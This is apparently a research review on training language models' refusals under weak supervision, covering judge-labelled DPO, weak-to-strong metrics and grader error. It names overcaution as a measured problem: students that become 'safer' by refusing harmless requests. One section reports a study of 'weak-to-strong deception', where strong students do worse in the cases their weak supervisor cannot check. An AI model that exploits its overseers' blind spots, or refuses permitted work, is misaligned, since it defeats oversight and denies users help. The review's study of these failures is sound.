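Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, measured refusals after training on a judge's rankings. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labeled pairs of answers in two ways. In the first, it acted as a judge, reading a prompt and an answer and giving a verdict such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance". In the second, it answered narrower questions, such as whether the prompt asked for explicit steps and whether the answer was mainly a refusal, and eight fixed rules turned its replies into a verdict. Both methods used a fixed order of verdicts to decide which answer was better.

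The two methods ranked 350 of 443 pairs the same way and the other 93 in opposite order. Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B-it with DPO five times on each set of labels. They measured how often the trained models refused 1,319 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 655 toxic prompts.

| Training | Refused harmless prompts | Refused toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Judge's labels | 45.58% | 84.76% |
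| Labels from the rules | 40.47% | 85.01% |

Training on the rule-based labels reduced refusals of harmless prompts by nearly five points, while training on the judge's labels left them roughly unchanged. Refusals of toxic prompts did not differ detectably between the two. Most pairs contained a helpful answer and a refusal that was unjustified under the rules, so many of the judge's 93 reversals probably rewarded the refusal. The responses were the same in both conditions, which is good evidence that the labels caused the difference.

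This comparison is less useful for deciding whether rules are better than judges in general. Lyu and Rahmani used pairs selected by the rule-based method, not by the judge, and they designed the comparison after seeing the results of their main experiment. The judge was also not weak, since it had 70 billion parameters and the student had 12 billion.

The study can't show what happened to answers that comply but add a disclaimer either. Its refusal detector searched the first 400 characters of an answer for refusal patterns, so it could count an apology followed by instructions as a refusal. The rules ignore disclaimers, so a warning should be less likely to cause a wrong label, but they can't distinguish harmful instructions from a safe alternative. If the labeling model labeled the question about car thieves as a request for a method, the rules would call both a safe overview and full instructions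 "harmful compliance". On prompts that people had also labeled, the model wrongly found a request for explicit steps 43 times and never missed one. Recording each step of the labeling makes such mistakes easier to trace, but the student still learns from them.

### Comparing SFT and preference optimization directly

No published study appears to have used the same weak safety judge for both SFT and preference optimization and then compared how the two students refuse. Afzali and colleagues come closest. They first trained students by SFT to imitate the answers that the weak labeler preferred, then applied preference optimization and compared each student with its SFT version. On harmlessness data, the reward model scored the later version higher about 72% of the time. Preference optimization can therefore improve on imitation with the same weak labels, at least as measured by a reward model.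 But it followed SFT rather than replacing it, and the higher score could reflect better refusals, more helpful answers or a shared bias.

Lyu and colleagues' mixed results for plain imitation and reinforcement learning from AI feedback don't answer the question either, because overall scores don't show which method more often trained the model to comply with a request while adding a disclaimer.

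Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, measured refusals after both stages of training, though without a weak judge. They translated an English safety dataset into Hausa, a West African language, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the full pairs. One version used 3,000 machine-translated examples that people had corrected, and the other added 7,000 uncorrected ones. Google's Gemini judged the results, with helpfulness and fluency scored from 0 to 1.

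| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Fluency of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT then DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT then DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model how to refuse and DPO taught it when. The table fits equally well with a less favorable reading, that DPO undid most of what SFT taught, because after DPO the model was close to the untrained one on all three measures. The refusal rate on harmful prompts can't distinguish between these readings, because Gemini counted 100% of the answers as refusals at every stage, even those of the untrained model, which could barely write Hausa. The extra 7,000 examples improved SFT but hardly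 changed the results of DPO. Each of their pairs contained two safe answers of different quality, so DPO could teach the model little from them about the boundary between safe and unsafe.

DPO can also weaken refusals that SFT has established. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on general human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, lowered refusal of harmful prompts by an average of 9.1 percentage points from its level after SFT. The average drop was 6.8 points for a version of the model that had seen safety-related text near the end of pretraining. On the benchmark with the largest drop, the two versions lost 15.5 and 11.7 points, respectively. These preferences came from people and did not target safety, so a judge can weaken refusal overall without misjudging any particular refusal. This may happen simply because most of the comparisons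 reward something else.

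## Which classification findings hold when the student writes text?

When students labeled text or ranked fixed answers, they usually beat their supervisors, and larger students often recovered more of the performance gap. On some tasks, it also helped to add a confidence loss, use an intermediate model between supervisor and student, or use several weak supervisors instead of one.

The table shows how well each finding holds for students that wrote text or were trained by preference optimization. "Mixed" means the experiments conflict. The last column describes the evidence closest to a generated refusal.

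| Finding from classification | Verdict | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Students beat their supervisors | Mixed | Free answers in conversations that include harmful requests |
| Larger students gain more | Mixed | Free answers to general requests |
| Confidence losses help | Mixed | Free answers to general requests |
| Intermediate models help | Supported, on narrow evidence | Probabilities of two fixed answers |
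| Several supervisors beat one | Supported, if combined well | Free answers to harmful requests |

### The same preferences, used in two ways

Yang and colleagues used the same harmlessness preferences for reward modeling and preference optimization. They trained each weak supervisor on 4,000 correctly labeled pairs, had it label another 4,000 for the student, and used a further 4,000 for testing. Their main preference optimization method was SimPO, which is similar to DPO but needs no reference model and averages an answer's log-probability over its tokens.

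Students trained as reward models beat their supervisors in most cases. Students trained with SimPO did worse than their supervisors when those supervisors were the two smallest GPT-2 models. Better supervisors improved the students' results, but the students still did not beat them consistently.

Both sets of students trained on the same pairs, but their training differed in other ways. The reward-model students learned from the supervisor's probabilities, which distinguish confident labels from near guesses, while the SimPO students learned only from which answer the supervisor preferred. The SimPO students were also first trained to imitate the preferred answers. Each result comes from a single run. The drop is therefore a reason for caution about preference optimization with weak labels, but these results don't show what caused it.

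It also isn't a result about writing. Yang and colleagues scored each fixed answer by

score = (1 / number of tokens) × Σ log p(token)

and counted the student as correct if the preferred answer had the higher score. Suppose that a student gives a hard refusal to the question about car thieves a score of −1.2 and gives full instructions −1.5. It passes, even if what it would actually write is disclaimed compliance. Nobody read a generated refusal to calculate these accuracies.

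*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) suggests why preference optimization may work poorly here. When comparisons are unreliable, keeping the student close to its starting point limits what it can learn, but letting it move further risks over-optimization. The paper instead uses the comparisons to decide whether a model's answer should replace a demonstration in the SFT data, then retrains the model from scratch. This worked better than DPO both with simulated supervisors and with people who had limited time.

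### Mistakes the supervisor would miss

Yang and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a second goal competes with harmlessness. They feared that a student might behave well where its supervisor could notice a mistake and badly elsewhere, which they call weak-to-strong deception. In one setup, they rewarded the student for moving further toward harm whenever it ranked a pair wrongly. In the other, more realistic setup, they added 4,000 pairs that taught helpfulness.

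The deception score is based on new mistakes, which are pairs that a student ranks correctly when trained on harmlessness alone but wrongly once the second goal is added. The score is the share of these mistakes for which a strong model trained on correct labels is at least 75% confident in the right answer and the weak supervisor is not. If the second goal causes 400 new mistakes and 120 meet both conditions, the score is 0.30. Because the score is a proportion, a student with four new mistakes can score higher than one with 400.

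In reward modeling, all scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the capability gap between student and supervisor widened. Preference optimization showed the same pattern, including with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

Yang and colleagues conclude that strong students can roughly perceive what their supervisors don't know and tend to sacrifice performance there. A simpler explanation is that the weak labels are worse in those cases. If a supervisor labels a pair wrongly, its confidence in the right answer is below 50%, so the pair automatically counts as unknown to the supervisor, and all the known pairs have correct labels. A student would therefore learn weaker preferences on the unknown pairs, and a competing goal could reverse those first without any deception.

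One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. A user asks about ways to steal electricity. The preferred answer suggests assistance programs and other lawful options, while the rejected one lists supposed methods of theft. The strong model trained on correct labels was 99% confident in the preferred answer, and the weak supervisor gave it 43%. The student trained only on harmlessness gave it 53%, barely correct. Adding the helpfulness data lowered this to 30%.

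Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels in a version of the score without a second goal. They consider the main version safer because it compares two students that learned from the same weak labels. That comparison shows that the second goal triggered the new mistakes, but not that the student was targeting its supervisor's blind spots, because the weak labels may have left the student's preferences in those cases easy to reverse.

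In another experiment, the student trained only on labels that were correct and in which the supervisor was at least 75% confident. The deception score did not fall. This seems to count against the simpler explanation, since the filter removed every wrong label. But the filter also removed every training pair that the supervisor didn't know, so the student still had no good examples of that kind. A developer couldn't use this filter, because it requires the correct labels. In reward modeling, giving less weight to uncertain labels had only a limited effect. The weights came from the same formula that Afzali and colleagues later used for DPO.

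Either explanation is a problem for a developer who trains a model to be helpful as well as safe, because the added helpfulness training may do much of its damage on requests whose dangers the weak supervisor doesn't understand.

### Do students still beat their supervisors?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, compared a classification task with a writing task, using the same five weak supervisors (0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters) for both. In the classification task, a Qwen student with about seven billion parameters judged whether an answer to a science question was correct. In the writing task (slot filling), a Llama 2 student of similar size read a command to a home assistant and wrote out its details in a fixed format. If the user asked for a reminder about a meeting, for instance, the student had to identify the time.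 The table shows the PGR for each supervisor, with and without a confidence loss, and for two ways of combining all five.

| Supervision | Classification | Classification, confidence loss | Writing | Writing, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.54 | 0.71 | −0.07 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
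| TinyLlama | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| All five, averaged losses | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| All five, Bayesian method | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Without the confidence loss, each single supervisor produced a student that outperformed it in classification, but only three of the five did in writing. The writing figures are also much noisier. The supervisors scored between 0.651 and 0.680 and the ceiling model scored 0.748, and because this gap is narrow, small changes in score cause large changes in PGR. For the OPT student without the confidence loss, the standard deviation of PGR over three runs was 0.715.

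Slot filling is very different from refusal. The student never has to decide how much information is safe to give. Each command has a reference answer, usually made up of words from the command, and a program can score the student's output against it.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tested free-form answers to general requests. The weak models had three billion parameters and the strong ones seven or eight billion, and all had already been trained to follow instructions. The researchers improved each weak model with DPO and used its output to train the strong model from the same family. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those of a fixed reference model on two benchmarks. The scores below are averages of four win rates, in percent.

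| Model | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model before DPO | 22.8 | 21.7 |
| Weak model after DPO | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| Strong model, no further training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Strong model imitating the weak model before DPO | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Strong model imitating the weak model after DPO | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Strong model trained with Tao and Li's method | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| Strong model imitating contrastive answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
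| The same model after DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

(The paper prints 29.6 as the average for the Llama weak model after DPO, but its four scores average 31.3.)

Strong models that simply imitated the improved weak model ended up performing slightly worse than it, and those that imitated the earlier version lost much of their original ability. Tao and Li's method, which uses the weak model's preferences between answers, did better than imitation. A weak model may therefore be more useful for comparing answers than for writing them, at least on ordinary requests.

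The contrastive method changes how the weak model writes. At each step it scores the possible next tokens by

score = log p(after DPO) − (1 − α) × log p(before DPO)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. This favors tokens that DPO made more likely, and a cutoff excludes tokens that the improved model considers very unlikely. The strong model imitates the resulting answers. It then trains with DPO, with the weak model's contrastive answers as the preferred ones and its own answers as the rejected ones. GPT-5 and human evaluators, who judged a tenth of the data, ranked the methods in the same order as GPT-4.

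As an invented example of how this might affect refusals, suppose DPO raises the probability that a weak model begins its answer about car thieves with "Sorry" from 0.1 to 0.4, and lowers that of "Some" from 0.6 to 0.5. The improved model would still most often begin with "Some" and give an overview. But with α at 0.5, "Sorry" scores about 0.24 and "Some" about −0.44, so the contrastive answer opens with an apology. The method strengthens whatever DPO taught the weak model, including any habit of refusing too much.

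The DPO stage is also risky because no judge checks that the weak model's answer is better than the strong model's. Wang and colleagues found that students became much less safe when the preferred answers came from elsewhere and the rejected answers were their own. The contrastive method may avoid this because the student has already learned to write similar answers, but the researchers did not measure refusals or harmful compliance.

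Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, came closer to refusal. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, in which a model has to answer politely or decline. Their student learns from how DPO changed the weak model's probability for each answer:

loss = [γ × (change in student's log-probability) − (change in weak model's log-probability)]²

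The loss also divides by the length of the answer. When γ is 0.1, as it was for these conversations, the student's target is ten times the weak model's change in log-probability. If DPO made an answer 10% more likely for the weak model, the student is trained to make it about 2.6 times as likely (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Zhu and colleagues found that alignment grew stronger as it passed from the weak model to the student, but a small γ accounts for some of this by design and would amplify mistakes too.

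GPT-4o mini rated the student's answers in these conversations better than those of a model of the same size trained by DPO on the human preferences. However, the win rates combine helpfulness with harmlessness, and Zhu and colleagues say they did not consider safety when designing the loss. When *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* repeated the method using only text that the weak model had written, the strong Qwen model's score fell from 35.2 to 25.6. The researchers attribute the weaker performance to this change in the training text.

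The results are mixed because success depended heavily on the method. A student that starts well ahead of its supervisor can also outperform it easily, so a developer should check whether training improved the student.

### Do larger students gain more?

In their two clearest cases, Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with the size of the student on the language benchmarks but fell on chess puzzles, where the student had to generate a move and the supervisor stayed the same as the student grew.

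On the benchmarks, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors, even though their training rewarded agreement. If this held for written refusals, a larger student would be less likely to copy a weak supervisor's mistakes, but nobody appears to have measured it.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports a larger gain from training a seven-billion-parameter model with a three-billion-parameter supervisor than from training a three-billion-parameter model with a supervisor half its size. The researchers conclude that larger students benefit more, but the larger student also had a larger supervisor. They also found larger gains when the two models were closer in size. Zhu and colleagues likewise got a better result from the larger of two weak models. Their student's score on a benchmark of difficult requests rose from 39.7 to 49.6 with a weak model of 1.5 billion parameters,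 and to 45.0 with one of 0.5 billion.

A larger student can make better use of the same supervision, but a wider capability gap between student and supervisor can also make the supervision less useful.

### Do confidence losses help?

The confidence loss was the most successful remedy on the language benchmarks of Burns and colleagues, although it slightly hurt smaller students. It trains the student toward a blend of the weak label and the student's own choice:

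target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's choice

Suppose the supervisor gives a response a 40% chance of being harmful, while the student gives it 80%. The student's prediction rounds to 1. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, so the student learns to classify the response as harmful despite the weak label.

Even in classification, the loss doesn't always help. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2 to supervise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The loss raised PGR from 0.46 to 0.61 on science questions but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.11 on yes-or-no reading questions. Their alternative trains the student to predict whether it knows the answer, and uses the student's own label only when that prediction is high. This method reached a PGR of 0.15 on the reading questions. However, training the predictor requires questions with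 known answers, and a predictor trained on science questions did no better than chance at recognizing which math problems the student could solve.

In Cui and colleagues' writing task, the confidence loss lowered PGR for every single supervisor except OPT, one of the five, whose result without the loss was very unstable. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, the loss seems to have raised the average score of both strong models by 1.9 points, judging by their scores when imitating the weak model before DPO. Both models still scored about ten points below their starting scores.

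The loss may suit labels better than text because the student's choice in classification is its answer to the developer's question, while in writing it is the most likely next token. If a weak supervisor writes a refusal but the student's most likely first token is "Sure", the loss adds weight to "Sure". This could be harmful for a pretrained model, since those Qi and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to most harmful requests. Researchers would need to test the loss on written refusals before relying on it for safety training.

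### Do intermediate models help?

In bootstrapping, the weak supervisor trains a somewhat larger intermediate model, which then trains a still larger one. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models for chess. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept improving with student size instead of leveling off. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modeling.

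Burns and colleagues suggest that the method helps on tasks where a wide gap between the models does the most harm, such as chess. It is unclear whether refusal is such a task. The method did not improve reward modeling, which is a reason to doubt it would help with refusals, since reward models are often used to train them.

Yang and colleagues report more encouraging results. They placed one intermediate model between each weak supervisor and Mistral-7B, then trained the final student with SimPO on harmlessness and helpfulness together. This raised accuracy and consistently lowered the deception score, but much of the problem remained. They think the intermediate model could judge some cases that the original supervisor could not. The simpler explanation also fits, because such a model would give the student better labels.

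The evidence for this finding comes from one task with generated moves and one with preference optimization. No study has used an intermediate model to teach refusals and then examined the text the final student wrote.

### Do several supervisors beat one?

Using several supervisors did help in Cui and colleagues' writing task. The best student trained with a single supervisor scored 0.702. Students trained with all five scored 0.716 with averaged losses and 0.721 with the Bayesian method. The weak models' written outputs differed more than their class labels did, so there were more chances for one model's output to offset another's errors.

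The Bayesian method treats the five supervisors as a small sample of possible opinions. The student predicts a distribution over the labels that such supervisors might give, rather than fitting each label as if it were certain. For written text, the method also needs each supervisor's confidence in every word. Different models split words into different tokens, so Cui and colleagues multiply the weak model's token probabilities to get a probability for the whole word, then divide that among the student's tokens. If a weak model writes a word as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the word's probability is 0.72.

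PGR fell from 0.67 to −0.15 when the student treated every written token as certain instead of using these probabilities. A person who writes an example refusal doesn't provide such probabilities, so the method would be harder to use with human supervisors. The developers also weighted supervisors by performance, which requires correct answers to measure. With equal weights, PGR was 0.59.

Finally, Cui and colleagues had the student write several outputs for each command. The weak models scored each output by the probability they assigned to it, and the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs formed a pair for conservative DPO. PGR rose from 0.67 to 0.71 on average and improved in all three runs, although the underlying score rose only from 0.721 to 0.724. Using this method for refusals would be risky, because weak models might give the highest score to an output that opens with a familiar apology,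 whatever follows it.

Adding supervisors can also make a student worse. In another method, each weak model proposed several answers, and the student imitated the one chosen by the group's combined scores. Going from three supervisors to five reduced PGR from 0.43 to 0.04. Most of the loss disappeared when TinyLlama could propose answers but not score them. Cui and colleagues attribute the loss to TinyLlama's poor performance on the task, yet it had the second-highest score of the five when writing its own answers. How well a model writes answers may therefore be a poor guide to how reliably it scores them.

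Lyu and colleagues provide the evidence closest to refusal. Their students wrote free-text answers to prompts from two safety datasets, and results improved as the researchers added weak supervisors over several rounds of training. This supports using more than one supervisor to write safe answers. It gives less support for using a panel of weak judges, since the juries that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested still favored apologies when most of their members did.

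## What would recovered performance mean for open-ended refusals?

PGR is easy to interpret when a test has known answers, because four conditions usually hold:

- A single score captures what matters.
- It is clear whether a higher or a lower score is better.
- The ceiling model scores clearly above the weak supervisor.
- The grader treats the outputs of all three models alike.

Open-ended refusals can break all four. A single score can't measure both harm and usefulness. For example, a student that refuses every question about cars never reveals anything dangerous, so it gets a perfect harm score even though it is useless to car owners.

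A refusal rate can also be either too high or too low. Suppose a model should refuse 60% of the requests in a test. The weak supervisor refuses 40%, the ceiling model 60% and the student 80%. PGR is then (80 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 2, which looks like a great success, but the student's rate is as far from the right one as its supervisor's. Reversing both differences, as one can for Ye and colleagues' toxicity scores, wouldn't help, because the best refusal rate lies between the supervisor's and the student's.

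### When grader errors cancel out

Suppose a grader accepts or rejects each answer. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are truly acceptable, *t* the rate at which the grader accepts acceptable answers, and *f* its false-accept rate. The share of answers it accepts is

q = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses the same equation for model judges in general. The difference t − f is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often.

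If *t* and *f* are the same for all three models, subtracting one accepted share from another removes the separate *f*:

q(student) − q(weak) = (t − f) × [p(student) − p(weak)]

The gap between the ceiling model and the weak supervisor shrinks by the same factor. Dividing one gap by the other cancels *t* − *f*, so the measured PGR equals the true PGR as long as *t* and *f* differ.

For example, suppose the true share of acceptable answers is 0.60 for the weak supervisor, 0.75 for the student and 0.90 for the ceiling model. The true PGR is then 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. A grader with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2 accepts 0.62, 0.725 and 0.83 of their answers. All three scores are wrong, but the PGR calculated from them is still 0.105 / 0.21 = 0.5.

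*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that a reported improvement may come from a judge's errors. Unlike raw scores, PGR avoids this problem as long as the judge's error rates are the same for every model compared. But a poor judge still shrinks the measured gaps, so random variation has more effect on the ratio.

### When the grader misreads one model more

If a weakly supervised student was rewarded in training for bad answers that look safe, its remaining bad answers will probably look safe to the grader more often than the other two models' bad answers will.

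Suppose the student's bad answers are mostly hedged, and the grader accepts 60% of them instead of 20%. The student's accepted share rises to 0.825, and PGR rises to about 0.98. The student seems to match the ceiling model, even though a quarter of its answers are unacceptable, compared with a tenth of the ceiling model's.

If the grader instead misreads the student's good partial answers, so that *t* falls to 0.6 for the student alone, the student's accepted share drops to 0.5 and its PGR to about −0.57. The student then appears worse than its supervisor, even though it recovered half of the gap.

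| Grader's error rates | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Same for all (t = 0.9, f = 0.2) | 0.62 | 0.725 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| f = 0.6 for the student | 0.62 | 0.825 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| t = 0.6 for the student | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.83 | −0.57 |
| f = 0.6 for the student and the ceiling model | 0.62 | 0.825 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| t = 0.7 for the ceiling model | 0.62 | 0.725 | 0.65 | 3.50 |

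The last two rows show that grading errors on the other models also matter. If both strong models write bad answers that look safe, PGR is too high even though the grader treats the two alike. If the ceiling model has learned to give partial answers and the grader rejects many of them, the measured gap between the ceiling and weak models nearly disappears and PGR rises to 3.5.

When only the student's error rates differ, at t′ and f′, the error in PGR is

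[(t′ − t) × p + (f′ − f) × (1 − p)] / [(t − f) × (ceiling's share − weak supervisor's share)]

where *p* is the student's truly acceptable share. In this example, lowering the student's *t* by 5 points lowers PGR by 0.18, while raising its *f* by 5 points raises PGR by only 0.06. Misread good answers have more effect because the student writes three times as many good answers as bad ones. A validation study could easily overlook a difference of 5 points.

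### Do error rates differ in practice?

A judge's error rates can differ enough between two models to reverse their ranking. Fiedler had model judges grade the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. For the judge Mistral Large, t − f was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting the scores as if the judge had the same error rates on both models widened that gap to 33 points.

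*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the accuracy of safety judges can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Judges can differ in the direction of their bias too. Disclaimers make some judges more lenient, but when Zhou and colleagues added one kind of disclaimer to harmful answers, ten of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts changed from safe to unsafe and none changed the other way.

In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) had four models answer clinical questions, many of which lacked important information. Each model answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that told it to check whether the evidence was sufficient. With GPT-5.4-nano as the main judge, the rate of unsafe overconfident answers fell from 49.3% with the ordinary prompt to 24.7% with the other. With Claude Sonnet 5 as a second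 judge of the same answers, the rate fell by only 13.1 points.

Clinicians who reviewed samples found that the main judge flagged every unsafe answer and 45% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it would flag at least 45% of any set of answers, but it flagged only 24.7% of the answers to the careful prompt. Its false-alarm rate was therefore probably lower on those answers than on the clinicians' samples, although the samples were small. Changing the prompt had changed how the models wrote, as safety training also does.

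The wording of the policy also affects the verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewording a safety policy changed the pass/fail verdict on 2.9% to 7.4% of items. If the new wording affected all three models alike, PGR would change little. But if only the student's accepted share shifted by 5 points in the example above, PGR would change by 0.24.

### A grader that resembles the student

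Similarity between the grader and the student can also make their error rates differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how similar two models are by how often they make the same mistakes:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two-way labels, observed agreement is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

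The study asked nine judges to mark free-text answers from a range of models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

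A grader similar to the student may miss the same dangerous detail, which raises *f* for the student. The ceiling model shares the student's pretraining, so the grader may raise its *f* too. Raising both scores can still inflate PGR, as the table shows.

A grader similar to the weak supervisor would overlook more of the student's errors than of the ceiling model's. The student's training rewarded the errors that the supervisor accepted, while the ceiling model learned from trusted labels.

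The best grader would differ from both, but such a grader may be getting harder to find. Across 130 models, the study found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. These are correlations, and the researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, so we don't know how strong the effect is for refusals.

### When the ceiling is barely higher

Even with a perfect grader, a narrow gap between the ceiling model and the weak supervisor makes PGR unstable. The PGR above 15 that Le and colleagues found on PKU-SafeRLHF was 1,537.5%, and another of their Qwen students had a PGR of −1,315.4%. The accuracies behind these figures are unremarkable:

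| Student | Weak supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling model | Raw gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, confidence loss | 87.97% | 89.20% | 88.05% | 1.23 points | 1,537.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful, SEAM | 71.05% | 67.63% | 71.31% | −3.42 points | −1,315.4% |

In the PKU-SafeRLHF test, the ceiling model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.42 points over three training runs. If its average had been 0.42 points higher and the student's accuracy unchanged, PGR would have been about 250%. With a ceiling average 0.42 points lower, PGR would have been about −360%, because the ceiling model would have scored below the supervisor.

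*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the weak model beats the ceiling model. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) mainly reports accuracy instead, because differences in PGR between weak supervisors gave no meaningful insight. Researchers can also choose models that are far apart in performance, as Wen and colleagues did. Their AI agents sometimes tried many random seeds and kept the best result, which would work especially well when PGR is unstable.

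The gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling model is likely to be narrow for hard refusals. Small models can learn to decline nearly all openly harmful requests, so a weak supervisor might avoid harm on 97% of them. A perfect ceiling model would then lead by only 3 percentage points. The gap may be wider on requests that call for a partial answer, but the grader is least reliable on those.

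### More than one acceptable ceiling

In a classification task, the correct labels largely determine what the ceiling model should learn. But trusted writers could answer the question about car thieves with either short refusals or careful overviews, neither of them harmful. The strong model would become a different ceiling model depending on which answers it learned from.

The next table gives invented results for a weak supervisor, a student and two such ceiling models:

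| Response | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling trained on overviews | Ceiling trained on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 40% | 70% | 30% | 80% |
| Safe partial answer | 20% | 5% | 60% | 10% |
| Disclaimed compliance | 10% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Full compliance | 30% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Both ceiling models avoid harmful substance in 90% of their answers, so the student's PGR for avoiding harm is 0.5 with either one. But its PGR for safe partial answers is (5 − 20) / (60 − 20) ≈ −0.38 with the first ceiling model and (5 − 20) / (10 − 20) = 1.5 with the second. With the second model, the student's PGR rises as it gives fewer safe partial answers, even though this makes it less useful.

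The ceiling can be too low even when each question has one correct answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, training the strong model on correct labels raised its average accuracy by 11.2 points. The researchers estimate that combining the resulting model's knowledge with the weak supervisor's could increase that gain to 14.1 points. The supervisor was 4.1 points more accurate than the strong model was before training, and training on the supervisor's labels raised the strong model's accuracy by 7.4 points. Based on these averages, PGR is 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with the higher one.

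Burns and colleagues point out that tasks people can't evaluate would have no trusted labels for training a ceiling model. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) also uses a more practical reference, the same strong model trained on a limited set of correctly labeled examples. It divides that model's error by the student's, so a ratio above 1 favors weak supervision. The ratio would help a developer with a few hundred trusted refusals decide whether to train on them directly, but it still requires a single measure of error.

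Another option is to replace the ceiling model with a perfect score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, measure how much of the distance to perfection training has closed:

headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

This removes the random variation in a ceiling model's score. However, a model that refused everything could get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues also reject methods that reduce general knowledge, math ability or instruction following, but those checks would probably not detect that a model had started refusing safe questions about car theft.

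### Separate figures for harm, usefulness and context

Instead of one PGR, a developer could report three. Context needs its own test. One could ask each model the question about car thieves twice, once plainly and once with an announced plan to steal a car. A model passes if it gives the overview in the first case and politely declines in the second. These are invented results for the same models, using the ceiling model trained on overviews:

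| Measure | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids harmful substance | 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Gives a safe partial answer | 20% | 5% | 60% | −0.38 |
| Responds correctly to both users | 15% | 5% | 55% | −0.25 |

The student became safer mainly by refusing more, which the harm figure alone would not show. Afrasyab found a similar tradeoff in the medical study. The careful prompt reduced unsafe answers, but it also lowered the share of correct diagnoses on cases with complete information from 80.3% to 50.3%. The drop was 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and close to zero for GPT-5.5. The safety measure could not reflect this drop because it counted needless caution as safe.

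Separate figures for safety and usefulness can still hide whether the same answers are both safe and useful. If graders rate the usefulness of every answer, answers that comply but add a disclaimer raise the average. If they rate only the safe answers, as Yuan and colleagues did, the averages for two models come from different sets of answers. A model that is safe only on easy questions might then look more useful than one that is also safe on hard questions. Counting the answers that are both safe and useful, as in the table, avoids both problems but doesn't show how useful those answers are.

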